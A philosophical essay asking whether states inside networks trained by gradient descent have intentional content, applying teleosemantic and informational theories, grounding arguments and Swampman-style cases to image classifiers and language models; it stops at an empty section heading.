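# Do representations learned by gradient descent have intentional content?

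## What it means for a state inside a network to be about something

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through layers of simple arithmetic. For example, it might turn the brightness of every point in a photograph into a score for each kind of object the photograph could show. An automatic procedure called training, not a programmer, adjusts the details of the arithmetic until the outputs are mostly right. After training, the numbers in the middle layers often vary with recognisable things, such as whether an edge or an animal is present, or where the pieces are on a game board. Researchers who study these networks usually say that the numbers *represent* those things.

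Philosophers use the word "intentionality" for a state's being about something. As Dennett and Haugeland explain in *Intentionality* (1987), the word comes from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming and has no special connection with intending to do something. In their example, a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. A state's intentional content is what it is about, or what it represents as being so. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree over whether the numbers inside a trained network have intentional content, and much of the disagreement depends on distinctions that are easiest to see in one small case.

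A network trained to sort photographs might have a number in its middle layers, D, that stays low for cars and teapots and rises when the photograph has a dog in it. *Zoom In*, an article on tracing a network's connections neuron by neuron, describes a real case in which a network combines eyes, snout, fur and tongue into a dog head. Beyond reliably rising for dogs, what would it take for D to be *about* dogs?

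In everyday machine learning, a state needs little to count as a representation. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe the working notion as an internal encoding of data that a model can use for some operation, and they think it serves engineers well. Philosophers usually require more than a state that tracks some feature of the world; the state must also play the right part in the system. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort notions of representation by how much they demand. The least demanding requires only that a state carry information about something, so a person's heart rate represents how excited the person is. More demanding notions also require that the information be relevant to the system's goals and in a format that later stages could read, and some require that later stages actually use it. Hardly anyone thinks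 that a heart rate is about excitement in the way that a belief is about icebergs, so the interesting dispute over networks concerns the demanding end, where a representation is an internal state that has content and that the system uses because of that content.

### Vehicle, content and error

"D represents dogs" mentions a vehicle, D, and its content, dogs. The vehicle is the physical or numerical thing that carries the content. Here it is a single number, though many researchers now think that large networks spread their vehicles over many neurons, as directions in the space of the network's activations (the numbers it computes for a given input). Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the field's favourite word, "feature", is used both for vehicles, such as a neuron or a direction, and for properties of the input, such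 as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. This ambiguity matters because a researcher can find a vehicle and still be wrong about its content. They could locate D, plot it and switch it off without knowing whether it stands for dogs, fur, or things often photographed on lawns.

It also matters whether a state represents a single concept or a whole proposition. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active. Knowing this doesn't tell us whether the system represents *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. A concept such as *dog* also can't be true or false on its own, as the proposition *there is a dog in this picture* can.

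Many philosophers think the capacity for error separates representing something from merely varying with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses a crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. The person's state misrepresents because its content is *cat* but its target on that occasion is the paper. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), which looks for representations in the causal structure of a computation, also makes the capacity to misrepresent one of its conditions for representation.

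Correlation alone cannot make it possible for a state to be wrong. A tree normally adds one ring a year, so twelve rings mean that the tree lived for twelve years. Suppose a twelve-year-old tree has only eleven rings because none formed during one bad summer. If a forester counts them and reports eleven years, the error is in the report, not in the rings. Philosophers call the relation between rings and years, or smoke and fire, natural meaning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* stresses that it leaves no room for falsity. Colleen's spots mean measles only if she has measles, whereas the sentence "Colleen currently has measles" means the same thing whether or not she has them.

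More sophisticated statistics do not help. Baker and colleagues give the example of prismatic glasses that flip the image entering the eye. Someone wearing them reaches left for an object that is on the right, and the obvious explanation is that the visual system has misrepresented where the object is. Yet the flipped image carries exactly as much information about the object's position as the unflipped one. Similarly, if D fell for every dog by as much as it used to rise, it would carry the same information about dogs as before, even if the later layers still treated a high D as the sign of a dog and got the pictures wrong.

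### Dog, or dog-or-fox-at-dusk

Suppose a photograph of a fox at dusk also raises D, and the network outputs "dog". The causes of D fit the natural reading, that D means *dog* and misrepresented the fox, no better than they fit another, that D means *dog-or-fox-at-dusk* and there was no error. Any mistake can be explained away like this, by adding the awkward case to the content. Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty its best-known form in 1984, as the disjunction problem. It threatens any theory that derives content directly from causes, because without a principled reason to exclude the fox, the theory implies that misrepresentation never happens.

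One early proposal, from Dennis Stampe, was to count only the causes that operate under normal conditions. Foxes do not raise D in good light and at a sensible distance, so they would not count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two replies from Fodor. First, even if only dogs raise D in good light, its content might be *dog-in-good-light*, and the dusk picture would still pose a problem. Second, even if in good light D means *dog*, it need not mean the same at dusk, which is when the mistake is supposed to happen.

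A related problem is where along the causal chain the content lies. Reflected light, a lens and a grid of pixels come between a dog and D, and D varies with all of them. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, call this the distality problem, and they call the challenge of solving it together with the disjunction problem "the hard problem". The distality problem looks worse for a picture-sorting network than for an animal, because an animal can walk round the dog and sniff it, while the network receives only the pixel grid.

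One way to decide what a state represents is to consider what the state is for. People often see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose, as Baker and colleagues do for the sake of argument, that a face-sensitive region of the brain responds to outlets just as it does to faces. If content depends only on information, the region represents *face-or-outlet* and is never wrong. But if the region's function is to pick out other humans, its response to an outlet is a failure, and it makes sense to count it as misrepresentation. Teleosemantics, the family of theories on which content depends on function, builds on this idea. It has rivals, and none of the approaches has won general agreement.

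### Original and derived content

Appealing to a task raises the question of whose task it is. In Dennett's example, a soft-drink machine built in the United States goes into an internal state, Q, when someone inserts a quarter. Some worthless slugs also put it into Q, and those cases count as errors. Someone then ships the machine to Panama. Standard vending machines could not distinguish Panama's quarter-balboas, at least those from 1966 to 1984, from American quarters, so the balboas put the machine into Q too. Balboas are now the right coins and an American quarter counts as a slug, because the machine's owners use it for a different purpose, although nothing inside it has changed.

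State Q has derived content, which is content that comes from the people who use or interpret it. The standard example is the sentences in a book. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* explains that they get their aboutness from the states of mind of writer and reader. Original content is content that a state has without an interpreter. Most philosophers who draw the distinction think that human thoughts have original content, since otherwise it is hard to see where derived content could come from.

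Dennett and Haugeland set out a line of thought on which D is no better off than Q. On this view, a chess computer has states that represent the current position and processes that investigate possible continuations, but their content is all derived because the machine is a tool or a toy. They find the theme persuasive but remark that it "is not really an argument". Dennett himself thinks the contrast between original and derived content is a mistake. He holds that a remembered shopping list has exactly the same status as one on paper, and that human content is derived too, with natural selection in place of the designer. If he is right, whether D's content is original matters much less, though one would still want to know what the content is.

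Recent work on language models has revived the sceptical view. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that these models have only derived intentionality, which comes from human interpretive practices. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) goes further about words, arguing that even the standing meaning of an expression depends on speakers' intentions and other attitudes, so text from a system without them has no meaning. That argument does not obviously apply to D, because D is not a word of English and no convention governs it.

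D also differs from Q in a way that seems important. Engineers built the coin detector to detect quarters. The picture-sorter's engineers chose its task and collected the labelled photographs, but nobody designed D or assigned it a meaning, and it was already operating in the network before any researcher found it. A sceptic can answer that the engineers' purposes reach D through the labels. A defender of original content has to show that training itself can give D a function that it would keep even if everyone forgot what the network was for.

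None of this requires the network to understand anything or to be conscious. Theories of content typically concern something more basic than grasping a meaning or being aware of it. Chalmers thinks that even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as a goal, and he uses deliberately undemanding terms to leave aside whether AI systems have minds. Most philosophers treat intentionality and consciousness as separate problems. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, John Searle and Galen Strawson hold that intentionality derives from consciousness. Someone who agrees with them will want to know whether a network is conscious before granting it any original content.

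### Two things called counterfactual

Beliefs and desires can be about things that do not exist. People have believed in Poseidon, and someone can want a two-ton diamond even though none has ever existed. A state can also be about a situation that could have been real but isn't, such as a chess move that a player considers and rejects. This counterfactual content is hard to explain by correlation, because there is nothing for the state to correlate with. Baker and colleagues cite place cells in the mouse brain, which are neurons that normally respond to the animal's location. Some researchers interpret these cells as also representing imagined maze routes that the mouse has never taken.

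Experimenters also use "counterfactual" for tests of what the network would have done if D had been lower. They run the network on a dog picture, force D down partway through, and see whether the score for "dog" drops. If it does, the later layers were using D. The test doesn't show whether D's content concerns anything non-actual. A thermostat would pass such a test, since warming the sensor turns the heating off, yet its state only ever concerns the present temperature. And a state that matches an unplayed chess move might fail the test if nothing downstream depends on that state. Evidence that the network uses a state therefore can't replace evidence that the state's content concerns something non-actual, although a good case for counterfactual content will normally need both.

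### How training sets the numbers

The defender of original content relies on training, which adjusts a network's weights. In *What is backpropagation really doing?*, Sanderson (2017) describes a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, with four layers and 13,002 adjustable numbers, most of them weights. A weight fixes how strongly one neuron influences a neuron in the next layer. To compute a neuron's activation, the network multiplies each activation in the previous layer by the corresponding weight, sums the results, adds another adjustable number called the bias, and applies a simple function to the total. Activations therefore change with every picture, while the weights stay fixed until the next training step. Chalmers draws a matching distinction for content, on which an active judgement would be in the activations and a standing belief that is not in use would be in the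 weights.

Before training, the outputs are effectively random. Show the network a handwritten 2 and it might score 5 and 8 highest. The training program compares the ten output scores with the scores it should have given, squares the differences and adds them up. The result is the loss for that picture, and the average over all the pictures is the loss for the network. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards from the output layer to calculate how sensitive the loss is to each weight. The list of these sensitivities is the gradient. In Sanderson's illustration one weight has a gradient component of 3.2 and another of 0.1, so a small change to the first affects the loss 32 times as much. Finally the program changes every weight slightly, in proportion to its component and in the direction that lowers the loss:

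$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

This is gradient descent, where *w* is a weight, *L* is the loss, and *η* is a small number that sets the step size. In practice, the program estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, perhaps a hundred, updates the weights, and moves on to the next batch. Using small batches makes each step less accurate but much faster.

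The training procedure contains no explicit reference to D and uses the label "dog" only to compute the loss. D comes to respond to dogs because, given the weights elsewhere in the network, small changes that increase this response repeatedly lower the loss. The program calculates each change from the current weights and data, whereas evolution depends on variants that happen to arise.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through more than one kind of training. In pre-training, the network reads enormous quantities of text and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the token that came next. The text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it.

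Developers then tune the same weights with a different signal. They may have people compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answer people prefer, and adjust the network to make answers with high predicted scores more probable. Or they may set problems that a program can check, such as sums or coding tasks, and reward the solutions that pass. Both methods score whole answers that the network has produced, and there need not be a single correct next word. A state that came to track dogs in pre-training did so because it helped to predict text about dogs, but it may survive tuning because people liked the answers it contributed to. On a theory in which a state's content depends on its history, this difference could change what the state is about.

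## Theories of content applied to trained networks

Theories that tie a state's content to its history were first developed for animals. *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* dates teleosemantics to the mid-1980s, when Ruth Millikan and David Papineau used biological function to explain how the states of a purely physical agent could represent the world as a matter of objective fact. Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics* (2016) motivates such a theory by pointing out that if sentences get their truth conditions from thoughts, we still have to explain how thoughts get theirs.

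A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Only the pumping helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, so it explains why hearts still exist. On the dominant view in the philosophy of biology, this makes pumping the heart's function, specifically its selected-effect function. A heart that stops still has this function, so stopping counts as a failure. Teleosemantic theories treat misrepresentation as the same kind of failure.

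According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleosemanticists usually allow functions to come from natural selection "or some other similar process". Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training is similar enough, because weights that reduce the loss tend to persist, as traits that increase fitness do. They grant that mutations are random and changes to weights are not, but they think this makes no difference to content. Every attempt to apply teleosemantics to networks depends on some claim that training is similar enough to natural selection.

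### Four accounts of the same state

Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of principle in theories of content. Under an information principle, a state's causes determine its content, and under a use principle, its effects do. Teleosemantic theories combine both kinds of principle with history, but differ in how much weight they give each. These weights affect what content a theory assigns even to D, the number that rises when a picture-sorting network receives a photograph of a dog.

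Fred Dretske started from information. On his definition, which Goldstein and Levinstein restate, D carries the information that there is a dog only if D's being high makes a dog certain, given suitable background conditions:

$$P(\text{dog} \mid D \text{ is high}) = 1$$

Carrying information, like natural meaning, leaves no room for error. Dretske therefore fixed a state's content by what it carries information about at the end of a learning period. If a fox raises D a year later, D misrepresents the fox. In his fuller account, learning recruits a state that already indicates something. Suppose a rat has an inner state that occurs when a certain tone sounds, and pressing a bar produces food only when the tone sounds. Learning connects the state to bar-pressing because the state indicates the tone, and indicating the tone then becomes the state's function.

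A network fits this account imperfectly. D indicates nothing in particular before training, and gradient descent changes what D responds to while also changing what the later layers do with it, so there is no existing indicator to recruit. The probability of a dog given D is also unlikely to reach 1, because a few pictures without dogs will probably still raise D when training ends. In a language model, it isn't obvious when the learning period ends, since tuning follows pre-training. A defender of Dretske could require only that D raise the probability of a dog, as some informational theorists do, and could stipulate a learning period. But what D represents would then depend largely on those stipulations.

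Information is also central to Karen Neander's theory, though her book *A mark of the mental* offers the theory only for sensory and perceptual representations that don't involve concepts. On her view, a perceptual state represents the feature it has the function of responding to. Toads have states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and natural selection favoured those states because toads that had them caught more flies. For Neander, the content of these states is *small, dark, moving thing*. The corresponding content for D would be a visible pattern, perhaps a certain arrangement of snout, eyes and fur.

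Millikan gives more weight to the mechanisms that consume a representation. The consumers of a honeybee's dance are the bees that watch it and fly off in a direction that depends on it. Their flight achieves what it evolved to achieve only if there is nectar there, so the dance's content is the location of nectar, even when a storm has stripped the flowers. In the toad's case, snapping feeds the toad only if the target is food, so on this approach the content is closer to *food*. In the picture-sorter, the earlier layers produce D and the later layers consume it by raising the score for "dog". Raising that score lowered the loss when there was a dog in the picture, or at least when somebody had labelled the picture "dog".

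A photograph of a lifelike toy dog might also activate D. If D's content is a visible pattern, D is correct and any mistake occurs later in the network. If its content depends on what the later layers needed in order to succeed, D has misrepresented a toy as a dog. The two theories can therefore imply different answers about whether D is wrong, even given the same facts about how the network was trained.

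Nicholas Shea's theory is the easiest to apply to networks. His doctoral thesis (Shea 2003) defended a theory of content for feedforward networks, in which signals run only from input to output. His later work starts from task functions. Roughly, producing an outcome is a task function of a system if the system produces it reliably in varied circumstances and some process, such as natural selection or learning from feedback, has stabilised its tendency to do so. What an internal state represents depends on which of its relations to the world, whether a correlation or a structural correspondence, explains how the system produces the outcome. Labelling pictures correctly is a plausible task function of the picture-sorter, because it labels even unfamiliar photographs correctly and its training favoured weights that produced correct labels. D's correlation with dogs helps explain how the picture-sorter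 does this, so on this theory D represents dogs.

This result depends on how one describes the task. "Say whether there is a dog" and "give the label that a person would give" fit the training almost equally well, but under the second description D might represent something about people's labelling habits. Most of the dispute about networks trained only on text is over this kind of difference, though it may seem pedantic for a network that sorts photographs.

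### From text to the world

In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked whether someone who knew no Chinese could learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where looking up one string of symbols would lead only to more strings. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes a version of this difficulty for language models, which compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols. The problem is to explain how a vector can refer to something in the world, and not only relate to other vectors, without an interpreter to supply the connection.

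Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the sceptical answer with a thought experiment in 2020. A very clever octopus taps an undersea cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, and starts to impersonate them. It has never seen a coconut or a tree. In the version that Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss, the castaways might never notice, yet the octopus's messages still seem to have only the meaning that the castaways read into them. Goldstein and Levinstein find the case much less clear. They argue that the octopus carries information about the islands, since it can predict what the castaways will write, and that a sufficiently capable octopus might form hypotheses about the unseen causes of the messages, as scientists do about microscopic things.

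Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers call grounding, and argue that only one, *referential grounding*, solves the problem. It connects a representation to the thing it represents. The others connect representations with one another, such as a word with an image or a database entry. Linking the word "dog" to an image of a dog helps only if the image is already connected to dogs.

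On their account, a state is referentially grounded only if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about something in the world, and the system must use the state because it carries that information. The state must also have a history that gives it the function of carrying that information, since otherwise nothing would count as an error.

They think language models meet the informational condition through the people who wrote the training text. Writers describe the world they encounter, so patterns in their words carry traces of how the world is. This connection is indirect, but so are many human ones. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because a chain of testimony connects them to it. Goldstein and Levinstein also appeal to long causal chains and add, with an example from Dennis Stampe, that a representation needn't be caused by what it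 represents. A drop in air pressure causes both a barometer reading and the coming storm, so the reading can represent the storm without being caused by it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that this requirement is easier to meet than the one about function, because informational relations are everywhere. The *proximate* function of a language model is to predict the next token, and whether it succeeds depends only on the text. An *ultimate* function is something broader that the model achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing a real situation accurately. The model's success could depend on the state of the world only if it has an ultimate function. Coelho Mollo and Millière offer two arguments that training creates such functions.

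The argument from post-training concerns the tuning that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In a simplified example, judges rank pairs of answers solely by which contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. Direct preference optimisation then adjusts the weights to make the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. Judges would prefer an answer that names Canberra as the capital of Australia to one that names Sydney, for instance. Over many such pairs, the adjustments favour internal states that correlate with the facts, because those states help to produce the preferred answers. The states thereby acquire the function of carrying information about the facts. A model that still makes things up can have states with this function, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping.

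Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument from pre-training, which they consider more controversial, rests on efficiency. There are vastly more ways to describe situations than there are situations. A network that learns the underlying variables that shape the text can use them for every description, which takes far fewer weights than memorising strings of words. They also draw on a mathematical result that minimising next-token loss is equivalent to finding the most efficient compression of the text. They argue that when a structured domain generates the text, the best compression follows the causal structure of that domain. Prediction would then favour states that track things outside language. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly argue that a model that has to predict the words of a physics textbook would do well to represent some physics.

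Coelho Mollo and Millière restrict this second argument to limited domains. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network trained on transcripts of the board game Othello, whose internal states appear to track the board. They also suggest that a prompt can itself create a world-involving standard, for instance by pairing colour words with numerical colour codes and leaving the model to continue with new colours. This suggestion is harder to reconcile with a historical theory, because no weights change while the model reads a prompt, so it is unclear what past process would have preserved the resulting states because of what they do.

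The efficiency argument makes a good case that tracking the world would help a network predict text, but it doesn't show that the world is the standard by which the network's states are right or wrong. When most texts repeat a falsehood, such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a state that matches the texts will lower the pre-training loss more than one that matches the facts. Evidence from Othello can't settle whether the standard is the text or the world, because legal transcripts never disagree with the state of the board. People disagree about many things, so the best predictor of what they write would probably track both the facts and who gets them wrong. Even then, training would favor states that track the facts because those states improve predictions about text.

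### About words or about the world

Several philosophers have concluded that pre-training gives a network no functions beyond language. Patrick Butlin took this view in 2021, though he has since modified it. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, supports it by imagining a language model trained on a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. The model would presumably still learn to predict the next token and produce new text in the same style, so next-token prediction doesn't guarantee any connection to the world. But this leaves the argument from pre-training mostly intact, because that argument depends on text whose patterns come from a structured domain, and an uninterpreted language has no such domain.

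Grindrod objects to the argument from post-training, and thinks it would be odd if such a comparatively small adjustment made the difference between having intentionality and lacking it. People ask whether language models mean anything because the models are so impressive, and most of what makes them impressive comes from pre-training. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, beat the earlier state of the art on a range of tasks without any tuning, even when the older models had been tuned.

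Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that performance and content are separate. Simple animals have states with content but do nothing impressive, and a system could do impressive things without having such states. Content depends on whether a procedure introduces the right standard of success, and a small amount of training can do that. Their position seems stronger. Later selection can also give an old trait a new function, as probably happened when feathers that had provided insulation became useful in flight. Tuning could similarly give a function to states that pre-training had produced for other reasons. Grindrod's evidence also comes from the GPT-3 period, when tuning was a smaller part of training than it is now.

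A more worrying problem is that tuning rewards what judges prefer, and real judges, unlike those in the simplified example, sometimes prefer a confidently wrong answer to a true one. Goldstein and Levinstein, explaining why someone might be sceptical, describe models as trained to predict text "and then to tell people what they want to hear". If the tuned states have the function of tracking what judges will approve of, their content concerns the judges. On Shea's theory, the content would depend on what explains the system's success. The facts are part of that explanation when judges check them and prefer answers for being true, but not when judges rely on a confident tone.

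The clearest case for content about text is a much simpler system. In 2013, Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues introduced Word2Vec, a small network that learns to predict missing words from the words around them. Once it has learned, researchers discard the predictions and keep the weights between its input and middle layers, which provide one vector, or embedding, for each word. The embeddings have striking regularities. The step from "man" to "woman" has roughly the same direction and length as the step from "king" to "queen", so that

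$$\text{king} - \text{man} + \text{woman} \approx \text{queen}$$

Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies a consumer-based theory like Millikan's to Word2Vec. It concludes that the descriptive contents of the embeddings are facts about the contexts in which words appear, rather than facts about things like kings and queens. Mallory classes the embeddings as pushmi-pullyu representations, Millikan's term for states that, like the bee dance, both describe something and direct a response. Mallory also argues that they meet Millikan's conditions for iconic representations, because changes from one embedding to another correspond to changes in what the embeddings represent.

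The mathematics of Word2Vec makes this reading attractive. Grindrod cites a proof by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg that one version of the algorithm implicitly factorises a table of how strongly each word is associated with each context word. The measure of association is pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{P(w, c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}$$

Here *P(w, c)* is the probability of finding word *w* near word *c*, and the denominator is what that probability would be if the words were independent. The value is zero for unrelated words and rises as they appear near each other more often than chance would predict. If the layer that consumes an embedding succeeds whenever these associations hold, they explain its success without any mention of monarchs, since a large collection of stories about an invented kingdom would supply the same associations.

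Mallory's conclusion doesn't strictly contradict Coelho Mollo and Millière's, since they would agree that predicting words is the proximate function of such a system. They differ over larger models. If whatever directly explains the drop in loss determines content, a pre-trained language model might be a far more capable Word2Vec, with states about very complicated facts of context. If a deeper explanation, which includes why the contexts are as they are, can determine content, the model's states might be about physics or geography. A consumer-based theory seems to favour the view that the states are about text, because the predictor's success depends on the world only through the text.

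One way to make the disagreement more precise is to hold the network's inputs fixed and ask whether the feedback could still have depended on the world. In pre-training it could not, because the same text provides both the inputs and the right answers. If the world had been different but every text the same, training would have produced exactly the same weights. In tuning, the feedback is separate from the inputs, so the same two answers about Australia could have earned the opposite ranking if the capital had been Sydney and the judges had checked. This difference supports the argument from post-training, and it would extend to tasks where a program, rather than a person, verifies the answer.

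The same test casts doubt on Coelho Mollo and Millière's view of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They doubt that CLIP achieves referential grounding, because the match is the only standard in its training. But people usually write captions by looking at the picture. If a judge's ranking can connect a network to the world because the judge checked the facts, a caption should be able to do so because its writer looked. Either CLIP is a better candidate for referential grounding than they allow, or the argument from post-training is weaker than it seems. The same applies to D, whose network learned to match human labels.

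A robot body doesn't settle the matter on its own. In the system SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps for a robot to perform, but the robot's successes and failures never change the model's weights, so Coelho Mollo and Millière think the body adds nothing to the model's grounding. RT-2's developers, by contrast, took a model already trained on text and images and trained it further to produce actions that achieve goals. In a later post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe newer systems of this type, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, in which training keeps at least some internal states because they help the system change the world in a particular way. This makes such systems much closer to the toad.

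Grindrod thinks the debate has focused on the wrong kind of meaning. On his view, a language model's words can have meaning because they belong to a public language with a history of use, even if the model's internal states represent nothing. He draws on Gareth Evans's distinction between producers of a naming practice, who can recognise the thing named and add information about it, and consumers, who pick up the name from others. Everyone alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and a language model could be a consumer of every name. This may well be right about the word "dog" in a model's output, but it leaves open whether anything inside the model is about dogs.

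### Does the explanation assume what it should explain?

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, raises a difficulty about how a system with no representations could first acquire them. Wu counts a state as a representation only if the system uses it in a way that is sensitive to its content and the state can be in error. Many systems encode statistical regularities without having such states.

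Wu grants that natural selection presupposes nothing about representation. But on a teleosemantic theory, a state can have content only if it is already part of an organised system that uses it to guide behaviour, and Wu thinks an account of the origin of representation has to explain how that organisation first appeared. Wu finds the same problem in Dretske's learning period, where a state can acquire a function only if the right causal set-up is already in place, and in Shea's requirement that a state belong to a suitable architecture. Wu takes this to refute teleosemantics as an account of where states with content come from, but not as a theory of which content a state has.

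The charge of circularity is easier to answer for trained networks than for animals, because we have a complete description of the network before and after training. Before training, the later layers already multiply D by some weights and add up the results. This is downstream use in a purely arithmetical sense and involves no content. After training changes the weights, the later layers do the same kind of arithmetic but have a different history. If teleosemantics is true, this history is enough to make the arithmetic count as using a representation. One can doubt that it is enough, but the description doesn't assume any content at the start.

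Wu's requirement about error is harder to satisfy. A mistake has to be a failure within the system's own organisation, not just a mismatch that an observer notices. A toad that keeps snapping at specks of dirt goes hungry. Once the picture-sorter has been trained, nothing computes a loss, and if D rises for a fox, nothing in the network detects the mistake. A historical theorist will say that training settled what counts as a mistake, and that the network need not be able to detect one. None of the four theories requires error to matter to the system itself.

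### Duplicates without a history

The best-known objection to historical theories comes from Donald Davidson. In his thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and by coincidence produces Swampman, an exact physical copy of a person. Swampman walks, talks and seems to remember his childhood, but nothing in his past explains why he has these states. Landau and Keren point out that the case is especially relevant to artificial systems, which have no evolutionary history, so a theory that allowed only evolution to fix content would have difficulty with all of them. Theories that count learning avoid that result, but they still have to account for duplicates like Swampman.

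Coelho Mollo and Millière construct the corresponding case for networks, a model they call *Swamp LLM*. Its random initial weights happen to match exactly those of a normally trained language model, but it has not processed any data. They accept that its states lack referential grounding, although it would give the same answers as the trained model. They argue that without a history, there is no objective basis for counting some of its outputs as correct and others as incorrect. They compare it with ants that happen to trace the shape of a word in the sand.

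In a variation, *Lucky Pre-Training*, M1 is pre-trained and then tuned, while M2 is only pre-trained but by chance ends up with the same weights. Here M2 does have a learning history. If the argument from pre-training works, some of its states have content, but those that depended on tuning for their grounding in M1 are ungrounded in M2. If such a state produced the same false sentence in both models, it would therefore be a misrepresentation in M1 but not an error in M2.

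Ordinary copies are unaffected, because when a company puts the same weights on thousands of machines, the training explains why every copy has them. The duplicates M1 and M2, however, would give identical results under every probe and intervention. So if history fixes content, experiments on a finished network cannot establish what its states are about unless researchers also know something about how it was trained.

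Shea also accepts that Swampman would lack settled content, at least at first. Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on his work to soften their verdict, since even brief further training would begin to give M2's states functions. Papineau replies more generally that teleosemantics is a theory of what representation turns out to be, like the discovery that water is H₂O, and not an analysis of what we mean by the word. An imaginary duplicate therefore doesn't refute this theory about actual minds, just as an imaginary liquid that looks and tastes like water doesn't refute chemistry.

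Swamp LLM is certainly imaginary. Large language models have more than 100 billion weights, so even if each weight had only two possible values, the chance of randomly hitting the right combination would be less than one in 2 to the power of 100 billion. Less extreme cases do occur. Developers sometimes average the weights of separately trained models, which creates a network that no training run produced directly. The new network has a history through the original models, but it is unclear which functions survive the averaging. Papineau's reply therefore protects the theory better for animals than for networks, whose weights people can alter almost at will.

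Another option is to detach content from history. Abram Demski's post *Teleosemantics!* identifies the meaning of a symbol with what it "has been optimized to accurately reflect". The implications for Swamp LLM depend on what makes a symbol optimised. Its states mean nothing if the criterion is the process that produced them, but they mean exactly what M1's do if the criterion is having a present structure that suits some goal far better than almost any other arrangement would. The structural reading fits most people's intuitions about duplicates, and a researcher could apply it without training records.

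It is hard to know which goal to use, because one set of weights can be extremely well suited to predicting text, pleasing judges and stating facts. The same outputs usually serve all three goals, but a mistake, such as repeating the popular falsehood about the Great Wall, can serve one and fail another. A training record at least shows what lowered the loss. A structural theory needs some other reason to count an output as an error when it fails by one standard and succeeds by another. Without that reason, the disjunction problem returns in a new form.

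### Whose function is it?

People choose the loss, collect the data and decide when to stop training. A sceptic about original content can argue that any resulting function derives from those people, as in Dennett's example of the soft-drink machine that was moved from the United States to Panama. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves say that design choices may give parts of an AI system functions to at least the same degree as parts of other artefacts.

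On a historical theory, D's content does not depend on the wishes of whoever is using the network, whereas a change of owner was enough to give the machine's state a new content. Suppose that someone buys the picture-sorter and, without retraining it, uses its "dog" label to count foxes at dusk. If training fixed D's content, D still represents dogs, and the new owner is making use of its mistakes. The owner's purpose can change what the printed label is for, but D keeps its function, and so its content, until further training alters it.

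The original designers' purposes are harder to set aside, because they shaped the training. How far intentions determine an artefact's function is in dispute, and Mallory (2023) took up that debate in a talk that preceded the article on word embeddings. But choosing a standard of success is different from assigning a meaning. Someone who trains a dog to find explosives decides what earns a reward, yet few people would conclude that the dog's states are about explosives only because the trainer interprets them that way. The comparison is imperfect, since the dog could already perceive the world before its training and a network with random weights could not. Still, it shows that a learner's content does not automatically become that of the person who controls the learning.

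Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point about language models. How a model's content arose depends on the people who wrote its training text, but the model could still have that content without anyone interpreting it.

Dennett's argument that human content is also derived would greatly weaken the sceptic's case. Suppose you want to experience life in the twenty-fifth century and can only get there by hibernating in a capsule. You build a robot to carry and protect the capsule, and because you can't foresee what will happen, you design the robot to find energy and avoid danger for itself. By the sceptic's standard, the robot's states have only derived content, because you built it for your own ends. But Richard Dawkins describes human bodies as survival machines for genes. If the robot's content is derived from your purposes, human content is derived from evolution in the same way.

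A sceptic can reply that you have intentions whose content you could lend to the robot, whereas genes and natural selection have no content to lend. Human content might therefore come from evolution without being borrowed from it in the way a sentence's meaning is borrowed from its writer. But this reply concedes that a process without any understanding can produce original content, so the sceptic needs to explain why adding a designer would prevent it. Shepherds have long selectively bred dogs for their own purposes, and a sheepdog's perception of sheep seems no less its own. The designers' choice of loss would be equally harmless for D, provided that gradient descent can create functions as breeding does.

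## How gradient descent differs from blind variation and selection

Selection chooses among variants that already exist, as a breeder chooses among puppies. In gradient descent, the training program calculates a change to one network and makes it. Goldstein and Levinstein think that this difference doesn't matter for content, and there are proofs that, under certain conditions, random mutation with selection moves a network's weights in the same average direction as gradient descent. Those proofs are correct, but people sometimes draw stronger conclusions from them than they support. They don't settle whether training gives states functions, because that also depends on what a function requires.

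### Three meanings of "blind"

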